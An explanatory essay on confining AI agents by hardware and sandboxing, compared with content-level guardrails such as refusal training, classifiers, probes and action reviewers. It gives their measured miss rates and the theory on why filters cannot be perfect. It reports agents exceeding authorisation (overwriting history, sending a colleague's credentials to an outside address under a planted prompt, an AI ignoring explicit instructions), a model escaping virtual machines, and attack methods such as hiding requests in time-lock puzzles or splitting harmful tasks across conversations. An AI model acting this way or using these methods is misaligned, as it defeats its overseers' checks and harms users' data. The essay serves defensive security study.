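# Physical and Mechanical Confinement of Advanced AI Compared with Semantic Guardrails

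## What confinement and guardrails each control

Safeguards on AI systems fall into two broad kinds. A semantic guardrail, or content-level guardrail, depends on a judgement about the meaning of the system's inputs, outputs or actions. Confinement limits what the system can reach or do through the way its environment is built, whatever its goals. Today's guardrails developed alongside language models. Confinement comes from the computer security of the early 1970s, and writers on AI adopted the idea decades before any AI system needed it.

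Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort customer complaints, and one complaint contains an instruction to send the customer file to an address outside the company. Guardrails depend on interpreting whether that request looks like theft. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests. A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, may scan the incoming complaint or the agent's reply. Another model may review the action before it goes ahead. Any of these can block a legitimate request or allow a theft, because an auditor's request for the file may read much like a thief's. A written instruction telling the agent not to send customer data outside the company is also a guardrail, but a weak one. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) cites an incident at the software company Replit in which an AI ignored explicit instructions in capital letters.

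Confinement does not depend on interpretation. The machine that runs the agent can connect to the complaints system and the customer database but not to the outside address, so an attempt to send the file there fails even if the complaint completely deceives the agent. This restriction also keeps the file from the auditor. If an administrator permits connections to the outside address, the thief's copy goes through along with everything else, because a network rule cannot distinguish theft from legitimate transfers.

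### Where the safeguards attach

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) points out that humans cannot directly understand how so many numbers produce an answer. Inference means running the trained model, when processors use the weights to compute an output from an input.

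That output is only text, images or sound. A separate program, the harness, turns the text into actions, and an agent is a model plus its harness and tools. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes this arrangement as a loop. The model reads its context, which contains the original prompt and every result so far, then requests a run of some program on some input. The harness runs the program and appends the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model stops. Each request is a tool call. In the example, reading the database is one tool call and sending the file would be another.

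Refusal training changes the model itself, affecting whether it makes a request at all. A classifier or reviewing model screens text at some point in the loop. Confinement limits what a request can achieve once the model has made it.

A guardrail can fail by misclassifying an action, or because nobody placed it where the action happens. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives an example of the second failure. An agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a content filter checks its outgoing email. Sensitive data leaves through the browsing tool, which the filter does not monitor. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, describes this as a mismatch between the boundary of what a system can do and the boundary of what its rules cover. In his account, incidents happen when a system can produce effects that its rules don't cover. He uses the word "theatre" for rules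 about effects the system cannot produce. He proposes an architecture in which the agent's code can only describe an action, and a single checkpoint either performs or denies it, so every effect is checked.

McCann's checkpoint is a form of software confinement, as are firewalls, sandboxes and hypervisors (a hypervisor is the layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from each other and from the host). A bug in any of these programs, or an intruder with administrator's rights, can undo the confinement. Physical confinement relies on hardware, wiring or mechanical parts that software cannot change. For example, if a cable is the only link between the agent's machine and the outside, and somebody unplugs it, no software on the machine can restore the connection.

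How much this difference matters depends on how secure the software is, and there is some old evidence that it isn't secure enough. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws for the common sandboxing and virtualisation products. Every major product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more would be found. A count of known flaws doesn't measure how hard the next one is to find, but it does show that none of these products can be assumed to be impenetrable.

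In security engineering, the trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security to hold. For refusal training, it includes the model's own weights, which is awkward because the model itself is under suspicion. For a firewall, it includes the firewall's code, its settings, the machine it runs on and the people who can log in to it. Even ambitious confinement designs may include a trusted component that judges meaning. Mickens and colleagues propose a special hypervisor for dangerous models, and its trusted parts include a detector of misbehaviour. Some of the detectors they sketch look for suspicious prompts or problematic answers.

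The attack surface is every point where a confined program can interact with what confines it, and so attack it. A virtual machine's attack surface is the set of calls and devices that the hypervisor offers it. Babcock and colleagues saw considerable risk in graphics processor drivers, which are complicated, need deep access to the hardware, and are hard for AI developers to do without. A classifier's attack surface is any text that anyone can cause it to process.

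### Anderson's three requirements

The usual test for a security mechanism of this sort comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, its main defence had been a barrier around the machine and its users, with everybody inside cleared to the same level. Sharing introduced a new threat, the malicious user who has legitimate access and can run his own programs. An AI agent that writes and runs code on a company's machine is in much the same position, whether or not it can be called malicious.

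Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. In the example, the agent's row would have "read" under the customer file and an empty cell under the outside network.

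Whatever does the checking has to meet three requirements.

- **Always invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **Tamper-proof.** A check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- **Small enough to verify.** Someone must be able to analyse and test it completely, since otherwise there is no way to know that it works in all cases.

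The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, and the system failed all of them. The hardware did keep each user's program inside its own part of memory. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and several teams of testers had already broken into it. Such testing can find flaws, but Anderson thought it provided little assurance, because when a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown. The same caution applies to a classifier that has withstood a month of attempted jailbreaks.

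Of the three requirements, a classifier can meet the one that it always be invoked, if engineers put it on the only path that tool calls can take. McCann's browsing tool is an example of what happens when they don't. Whether a classifier is tamper-proof is harder to judge. It can run on a separate machine where the agent cannot touch its weights, but the agent, or whoever wrote to the agent, composes the text that the classifier reads, and the right wording can flip the verdict without changing the code. That may not be tampering in the 1972 sense, but the effect is the same. The classifier fails the size requirement because, according to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), nobody can reason formally about the behaviour of a guardrail that depends on a language model to write or execute its checks.

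A disconnected cable is small enough for anyone to verify by looking. Software can't tamper with it, but a person can, and Anderson left physical security and user identification outside the reference monitor concept. The disconnection always blocks traffic that would have used that cable, but it doesn't stop data leaving through a wireless card or on an employee's memory stick. Strictly speaking, a missing cable isn't a reference monitor, because it has no access list and makes no decisions. It does well on the test because it denies every request, which also makes it unsuitable for a service that must exchange messages with customers, such as a complaints desk.

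### From the AI box to containment guidelines

Babcock and colleagues treat "AI boxing", "AI containment" and "AI confinement" as one idea. In 1986 Eric Drexler suggested confining machines more capable than humans so that people could study and use their output safely. In 1993 Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the readers would surely think of helpful advice that would also set them free.

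Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the human side of confinement with his AI-box experiment, in which one person played the AI and tried to persuade another, through conversation alone, to let it out. Babcock and colleagues take the result as a reason to think that people are a weak point in any box, though they call such studies informal. In 2010 David Chalmers proposed that developers restrict AI systems to simulated worlds until they understood how the systems tended to behave. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, turned that suggestion into a defined "AI confinement problem", echoing the confinement problem that Butler Lampson posed for ordinary programs in 1973. He claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he thought long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers "a little more time".

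The 2017 containment guidelines by Babcock and colleagues moved the subject from thought experiments towards engineering. They built on a problem described in the group's 2016 paper, *The AGI Containment Problem*. A prudent team tests a powerful system before using it, but the test may be dangerous because the system might tamper with the test environment, copy itself to the internet or manipulate its operators. A container makes the test safer. The guidelines sorted containers by the burden they place on developers. Light containment uses firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines, which researchers will tolerate. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as specialised hardware or outside supervision in real time. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence, and would allow it, for example, only a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in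 a race to reject heavy containment, because anyone who accepted it would fall behind.

They also distinguished semantic tripwires, which shut a system down based on the contents of its thoughts or plans, from technical ones, which react to events in its execution, such as a change to its own code. In 2017 they did not think it was feasible to design the contents of semantic tripwires, because most of the algorithms had not yet been developed. Language models have since made something like semantic tripwires practical, because agents now do much of their planning in text that another model can read.

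Many of these writers use terms from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what an AI can do so that it poses no threat "whatever its motivations might be", in the words of the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014). Motivation selection, which is close to what people now call alignment, tries to give the AI harmless or benevolent aims in the first place. Bostrom saw capability control as a supplement to motivation selection. The reading guide *Superintelligence 14* quotes his summary that no single method is best and that the set of methods should suit the situation.

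### The strong and the weak thesis

Two claims about confinement recur in this literature. The strong thesis is that confinement can replace guardrails, and the weak thesis is that it must back them up.

Few writers hold the strong thesis without reservations, but the newsletter *Hardware, Architecture, and the Final Gate* comes close. It objects that a software guardrail uses one non-deterministic layer to police another, and that the two fail together. Two unreliable layers still catch more than one unless their failures always coincide, so the objection needs evidence about how often they do. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) also leans towards the strong thesis. Citing jailbreak rates of 15–30% against leading guardrails, it calls semantic defence a losing game and argues for making forbidden data flows structurally impossible, though through a mechanism that works during inference rather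 than through special hardware.

Rice's theorem of 1953 provides a better argument for the strong thesis. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to "never does anything dangerous" because some programs have this property and others don't. Franco and Gershenson give the example of an agent that runs a harmless program first and a dangerous one only if the first program finishes. The agent is safe only if the first program never finishes. No general method can predict whether a program will finish, so no guardrail can be right about every agent.

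Because it is undecidable whether a program will do harm, McCann argues that designers should instead check whether each requested action is on the agent's list of permissions, which takes only a lookup. This is correct, but the lookup is easy because it doesn't settle what is harmful. Somebody still has to write the list, and McCann grants that a system will enforce a bad policy exactly as written. Franco and Gershenson count whitelists, along with guardrails, among the imperfect solutions. They also show that whether an agent will do harm becomes decidable once its context and running time have fixed limits, although the computation is still intractable. A guardrail that stops most thefts is still worth having, since the theorem only rules out a perfect one.

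The weak thesis has more supporters. Mickens and colleagues state it explicitly, writing that alignment during training "must be supplemented by sandboxing mechanisms" when the model runs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes limits built into the chip, lists behavioural safeguards alongside hardware ones and treats each as effective under its own assumptions. The assumption behind alignment training and content filters is that the model can be trusted to comply, which fails under jailbreaks and deception. Bostrom also holds the weak thesis, as do Babcock and colleagues, who regard containment as a tool for testing and developing systems with safer aims, and "not a long-term solution".

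McCann takes a position between the camps, with structural limits as the foundation and behavioural layers as additions. He restricts his argument to effects (database writes, messages sent and calls to other services) and leaves what a model says to a user to other methods. This restriction matters a good deal for the strong thesis. Removing a route can keep the customer file inside the company without a guardrail, but it can't prevent a dangerous answer to someone who is entitled to question the model, because that answer leaves through the one channel that has to stay open.

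## How content-level guardrails work and how often they miss

A request to a language model may pass through several guardrails before the user gets an answer, and if the model is part of an agent, a further check may apply to each action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published measurements for all of these layers. Because the company is reporting on its own products, the figures warrant caution, though several are unflattering.

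### From the prompt to the answer

The first layer is refusal training, which developers build into the model's weights before any request arrives. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model then responds to the whole conversation with either an answer or a refusal. This layer needs no extra program, so it adds almost no computation per request. On its own it is weak against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried a large set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and refusal training stopped only 14% of them. They had already discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safeguards, so every attack in the set had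 some chance of working. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals with further training.

An input classifier screens the prompt before the main model answers. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, train theirs from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed (explaining high-school chemistry) and what isn't (acquiring restricted chemicals). A model with no refusal training writes example requests and answers for each entry. The developers then use automatic translation, paraphrase and known styles of jailbreak to produce more examples, and train the classifier on the result. If a new danger emerges, they edit the list and retrain. The classifier requires running another model on every prompt, and it can block legitimate requests by mistake. It also has to judge a request without knowing how the main model will respond.

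As the main model writes, a probe can monitor its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute to produce each token (a word or part of a word). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe, which estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful at token t as σ(w·aₜ + b). The probe multiplies each activation in the list aₜ by a learned weight from w, adds up the results and a learned constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The method then smooths this score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

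A probe needs very little extra compute because the main model has already computed the activations. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion weights, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from human attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did.

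An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token it predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the prediction crosses a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tested each layer on a sample of prompts from their own bug-bounty programme. About 16% of the prompts worked on a model without safeguards and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had watered down their questions to get them past the safeguards. On the chemical-weapons set, an improved version of both classifiers together cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

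The improved version for chemical weapons faced only automated evaluations. The bug-bounty programme tested an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In that programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. The programme also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report seemed to show a complete bypass of the classifiers, but the team found that the surrounding software had kept sending up to 128 tokens after a classifier flagged the answer. The guardrail's trusted computing base therefore includes that software as well as the classifiers.

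Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that got past the pair, because one classifier read only the prompt and the other only the answer. Such attacks also tend to make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. To counter the attacks, the team used an exchange classifier, a single model that reads the answer alongside the prompt. It needed 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that needed less in front of it, which flagged about 10% of exchanges and passed only those on. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system decides on those exchanges using a weighted average of the two stages' scores.

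In the comparison of the four systems, an attack counts as a serious breach if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute (older pair = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
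| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is very large. The security ranking is less certain, because it depends on 13, 2, 5 and 1 breaches respectively. At the older pair's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced about 3.7 breaches, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. The improvement over the older pair therefore looks real, even if the order of the newer three is uncertain. The questions and bounties also changed between rounds. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, which work on most questions in a field, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

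### Reviewing an agent's actions

Those classifiers look for dangerous knowledge. An agent can do damage without such knowledge, by deleting the wrong files or publishing a password, so another kind of guardrail reviews its tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve file changes, commands and network access. In its newer "auto mode", a classifier decides whether to approve them.

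According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of tools because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

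Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Most other actions go to a fast first stage, which gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about the actions the first stage flags. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the second stage cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

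Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to clean something up as permission to overwrite its history.

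Guardrails miss more when the cases are harder. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises a stress test whose designers deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets close together. In that test, 81% of unauthorised actions got through, as did 70% of those that the classifier was supposed to review. This is a secondhand account and shouldn't carry much weight, but it illustrates that a miss rate applies only to cases like those it was measured on.

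The obvious alternative is to have people check the actions. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most prompts are for harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the rate at 97% and reports a more informative experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

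The testers had no code of their own at stake, and the result supports a product change Anthropic was announcing, so a programmer guarding a real database might do better than 13.6%. But this seems unlikely to close the whole gap. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command the tester had approved, and the reverse happened in 6. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

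An attack can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. It included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level guardrails judge actions by what the user wants, and because the user had typed this instruction, there was nothing anomalous to catch. It concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak. Auto mode now has a rule never to approve sending code or secrets to the outside, whoever asks. The user's consent therefore no longer matters, but the classifier still has to recognise that a transfer is a leak.

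### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Anthropic's May 2026 figures include a test of prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as the complaint containing a request for the customer file. In this test, a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could learn from each failure.

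Suppose a guardrail misses each attack attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)ⁿ. If p = 0.001, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

The measured figure is lower than 9.5%, which may partly reflect rounding, since a true rate of 0.055% would give about 5.4% after a hundred attempts and could be reported as "roughly 0.1%". The attempts may also not be independent. If one target in ten gives way 1% of the time and the other nine never do, the average for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded against only 6.3% of targets, because most of the attempts were against targets that never give way. Variation of this kind always brings the result below the simple formula.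 Adaptation has the opposite effect, since p rises as the attacker learns. The measured 5–6% is the net effect of these factors, and extrapolating from it to a thousand attempts would be risky.

Defenders can limit the number of tries, n. Auto mode falls back on manual approval after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. With a 17% miss rate, at least one of three independent tries would get through 43% of the time, although a classifier that has blocked an action will probably block a similar version of it too. Defenders can also lower the miss rate, p. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had beaten the auto mode classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to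 7%.

Some impressive results come from tests without a persistent attacker. In a test Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7 and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. The test therefore shows that attacks built for one model didn't transfer to its successors, but it is little evidence of how well the successors would resist an attacker who targets them directly.

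### What the impossibility results prove

Better training and bigger classifiers can make p smaller. Several theoretical results suggest that they can't make it zero, though each depends on assumptions worth checking against real systems.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat the output of a model that has had refusal training or similar tuning as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part, P = αP₋ + (1−α)P₊, where α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Prompt text typical of the ill-behaved part raises that part's odds, much as evidence raises the odds of a hypothesis. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β on average, where β measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart. However small α is, enough of these sentences will make the ill-behaved part dominate. The number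 required is about (1/β)·log(1/α), plus a term that depends on how complete the change has to be.

From experiments on Llama models, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, so a prompt of a handful of sentences would be enough. The logarithm limits how much refusal training can help, because making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only log 1000, or 6.9, to log(1/α). At β = 5, that lengthens the necessary prompt by less than a sentence and a half.

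The proof fails if training removes a behaviour completely, because α is then zero. It also assumes that the model divides into two distinguishable parts and that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt. Nobody knows how to extract these parts, so Wolf and colleagues approximated the bad part with a copy of the model that they had tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. Their theorem covers only the model. An input classifier might block the prompt before the model reads it, and a limit on prompt length might also help.

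External filters also have provable limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses Rice's theorem to show that no filter can always decide whether a program that a user asks a model to write is malicious. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and adds a second argument that does. Suppose a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks. A filter that reads only the answer can't tell a harmless text from a forbidden one encoded to look harmless. If the filter must stop every forbidden text that the user could decode, it has to block everything or nothing.

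The second argument holds only if the model encodes reliably, which models in 2023 often didn't, and the filter never reads the prompt. An exchange classifier does read the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result wouldn't cover such a filter, though the undecidability would remain.

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument is harder to rebut. A user can request harmless parts in separate conversations and then combine them into something harmful. They credit Isaac Asimov with a version of this argument, in which several robots together poison a man, each by performing an act that seems innocent. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can catch this, whether it judges meaning or just matches patterns. The attacker does have to know how the parts fit together, which rules out some of the people guardrails are meant to stop. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers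 should treat the problem as one of computer security and use its methods, such as access control and user monitoring.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles to show that limited computing power can keep a filter from detecting harmful prompts. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic device that hides a message until somebody has done a fixed amount of computation. It is quick to set, but solving it requires squaring a number over and over, and as far as anyone knows, extra processors don't speed this up. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an innocent prompt. A model with enough time can solve it and act on the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect that the prompt contains a hidden request. A second theorem covers filters on the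 model's answers, which may fail even if they have more computing power than the model.

The first theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the filter is much weaker than the model. The second assumption is realistic, because companies only want to run a filter on all their traffic if it takes little compute. Ball and colleagues also point out that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to align the filter. The model in the proof is less realistic, because its designer has built it to find and solve these puzzles. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. The second theorem is even more artificial, since it defines harm by a standard that neither the model nor the filter can access.

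The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter that lacks access to their internals, but it does not establish whether any model in use is one of them. It does not cover probes, which have that access, but nobody has proved that a probe would do better.

### Why an imperfect guardrail can still be worth having

Even if p can never be zero, one layer can catch attacks that another misses. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent. Misses do overlap, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

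How much a given miss rate matters also depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues consider someone without expertise who wants to carry out a long technical process. Their best attacker got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this sort of model only as an illustration, since real steps vary in difficulty and aren't independent. Still, each extra step lowers this attacker's chance of success, whereas in the earlier case the attacker needed only one success and each extra attempt raised it.

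Retries weaken this argument considerably. With three independent tries at each step, the chance of success per step rises to 94%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 52%. That assumes the attacker can recognise a good answer. Sharma and colleagues think that non-experts mostly can't, so they concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably enough that the attacker doesn't need to check the answers. On this view, a classifier that misses some attacks still offers real protection against amateurs, but less against experts.

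Misses are more dangerous when an agent has access to a production database, because a single missed action may be enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic says that its action classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", and acknowledges that the benefit depends on the user. A 17% miss rate is a large improvement for a programmer who would otherwise have switched off all the permission prompts, but auto mode is arguably a step backwards for one who reads every command carefully before approving it.

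## Separating the model from the computer that hosts it

Confinement can apply to the code an agent runs or to the model itself. With Claude Code, the model runs on remote servers while the commands it requests run on the programmer's own computer, and the sandbox covers only those commands. Guillotine, a hypervisor proposed by Mickens and colleagues, would confine inference as well. In both cases, a confined program can attack whatever it still shares with the computer around it, so it is most useful to know what a given form of isolation leaves shared.

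### From a shared kernel to a separate machine

Every program on an ordinary computer relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Because the kernel has full control of the machine, a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may gain full control too.

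The lightest form of isolation is the process sandbox. The program runs directly on the host, and the kernel refuses some of its system calls, such as those that would open a network connection or write outside one folder. The developers of gVisor, an open-source isolation system, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". They are promoting an alternative, but their reasoning is sound, because the filter blocks only some routes to a kernel flaw, and a flaw in any permitted call still exposes the whole host.

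A Linux container also gives the program its own process list, files and network interfaces, and caps the memory and processor time it can use. All the containers on a machine still share one kernel, so a kernel flaw that one container can reach exposes the others and the host. Stricter filters on system calls would help, but they break software that needs the blocked calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Amazon Web Services, notes that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224.

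gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. This kernel, the Sentry, is a rewrite of the Linux system calls in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. To the host, it is just another program with few privileges. If a confined program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a private table and the host's kernel receives no request at all. When the Sentry does need something from the host, it makes a system call of its own from a short permitted list. A flaw in the Sentry would therefore expose only that list and whatever files and connections the sandbox already had. To take over the host, an attacker would also need a flaw in the host's kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry. The disadvantage is that software can't use any Linux feature that the developers haven't rewritten.

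In a virtual machine, the confined program gets a complete guest operating system on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The guest and host share the hypervisor, including the software that simulates disks, network cards and other devices. A flaw there can expose the host and every other guest on it. This software can be very large. According to Agache and colleagues, QEMU, a common program for simulating devices, had more than 1.4 million lines of code, and KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, added another 120,000.

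gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, yet gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer. Code that simulates a device can be more complicated than a system call, and it often runs without any sandbox of its own.

Amazon built Firecracker to reduce this shared code. It keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, another language that prevents most memory errors. QEMU can simulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker simulates only disks, network cards, a serial port and, in fewer than 50 lines, part of a keyboard controller. It gives the guest a plain disk instead of access to the host's folders, because file system code is large and complicated. If a guest took over the Firecracker process, it would still be inside another sandbox with almost no files and only 24 permitted system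 calls.

The host's Linux kernel, including KVM, remains shared, and Agache and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Linux enlarged the trusted computing base. They defend this choice by citing a study that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which in their experience is mostly the code that a hypervisor uses. This is somewhat reassuring against accidents and ordinary attackers, but less so against an adversary that can search all of that code for those bugs.

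In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported that an OpenAI model had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times but never from Firecracker. It added that the model might have escaped Firecracker with more time.

Minimal virtual machines also add little overhead. Firecracker starts a guest in less than 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 megabytes of extra memory for each, so it belongs with the light containment that Babcock and colleagues expected developers to tolerate. It keeps overhead low partly by leaving out drivers, including the one for graphics processors (GPUs). The Firecracker of 2020 was therefore a good container for an agent's code, since an agent can run most commands without a GPU, but it was poorly suited to large models, which do most of their computing on GPUs.

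On a separate physical machine, the confined program shares no kernel, hypervisor, memory or processor with anything it must not reach. An attacker who takes over the machine controls only that machine, but can try to attack whatever it is connected to. Amazon runs hundreds or thousands of Firecracker virtual machines on one server, and buying a separate server for each would be too expensive.

Scoring schemes can blur these distinctions. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of a software company, describes a 2026 scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means no enforcement, a 3 means the kernel enforces limits irreversibly, and a 4 means "structural" isolation, in which the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A minimal virtual machine and a missing network device both score 4. That score is generous for the virtual machine, because KVM alone has 120,000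 lines of code that an attacker could try to exploit, and a missing device has none.

### How Anthropic isolates three products

Anthropic isolates each of three products differently, depending on which files the agent needs and how much the company expects users to understand.

On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer. Code that escaped the container would mainly threaten Anthropic's systems and its other customers.

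Claude Code needs access to a programmer's files, so it runs on the programmer's computer in a process sandbox. Commands in the sandbox can read files and can write inside the project folder, but they have no network access by default. These commands no longer need individual approval, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stops. Fewer prompts could still improve security indirectly, because Anthropic finds that users pay less attention to each prompt as they approve more of them.

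This sandbox is designed to let some commands run without its restrictions. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, and a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command unrestricted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received reports of three flaws that allowed code to run before the user had consented to anything. A sandbox that starts after code has already run fails Anderson's requirement that the check always apply.

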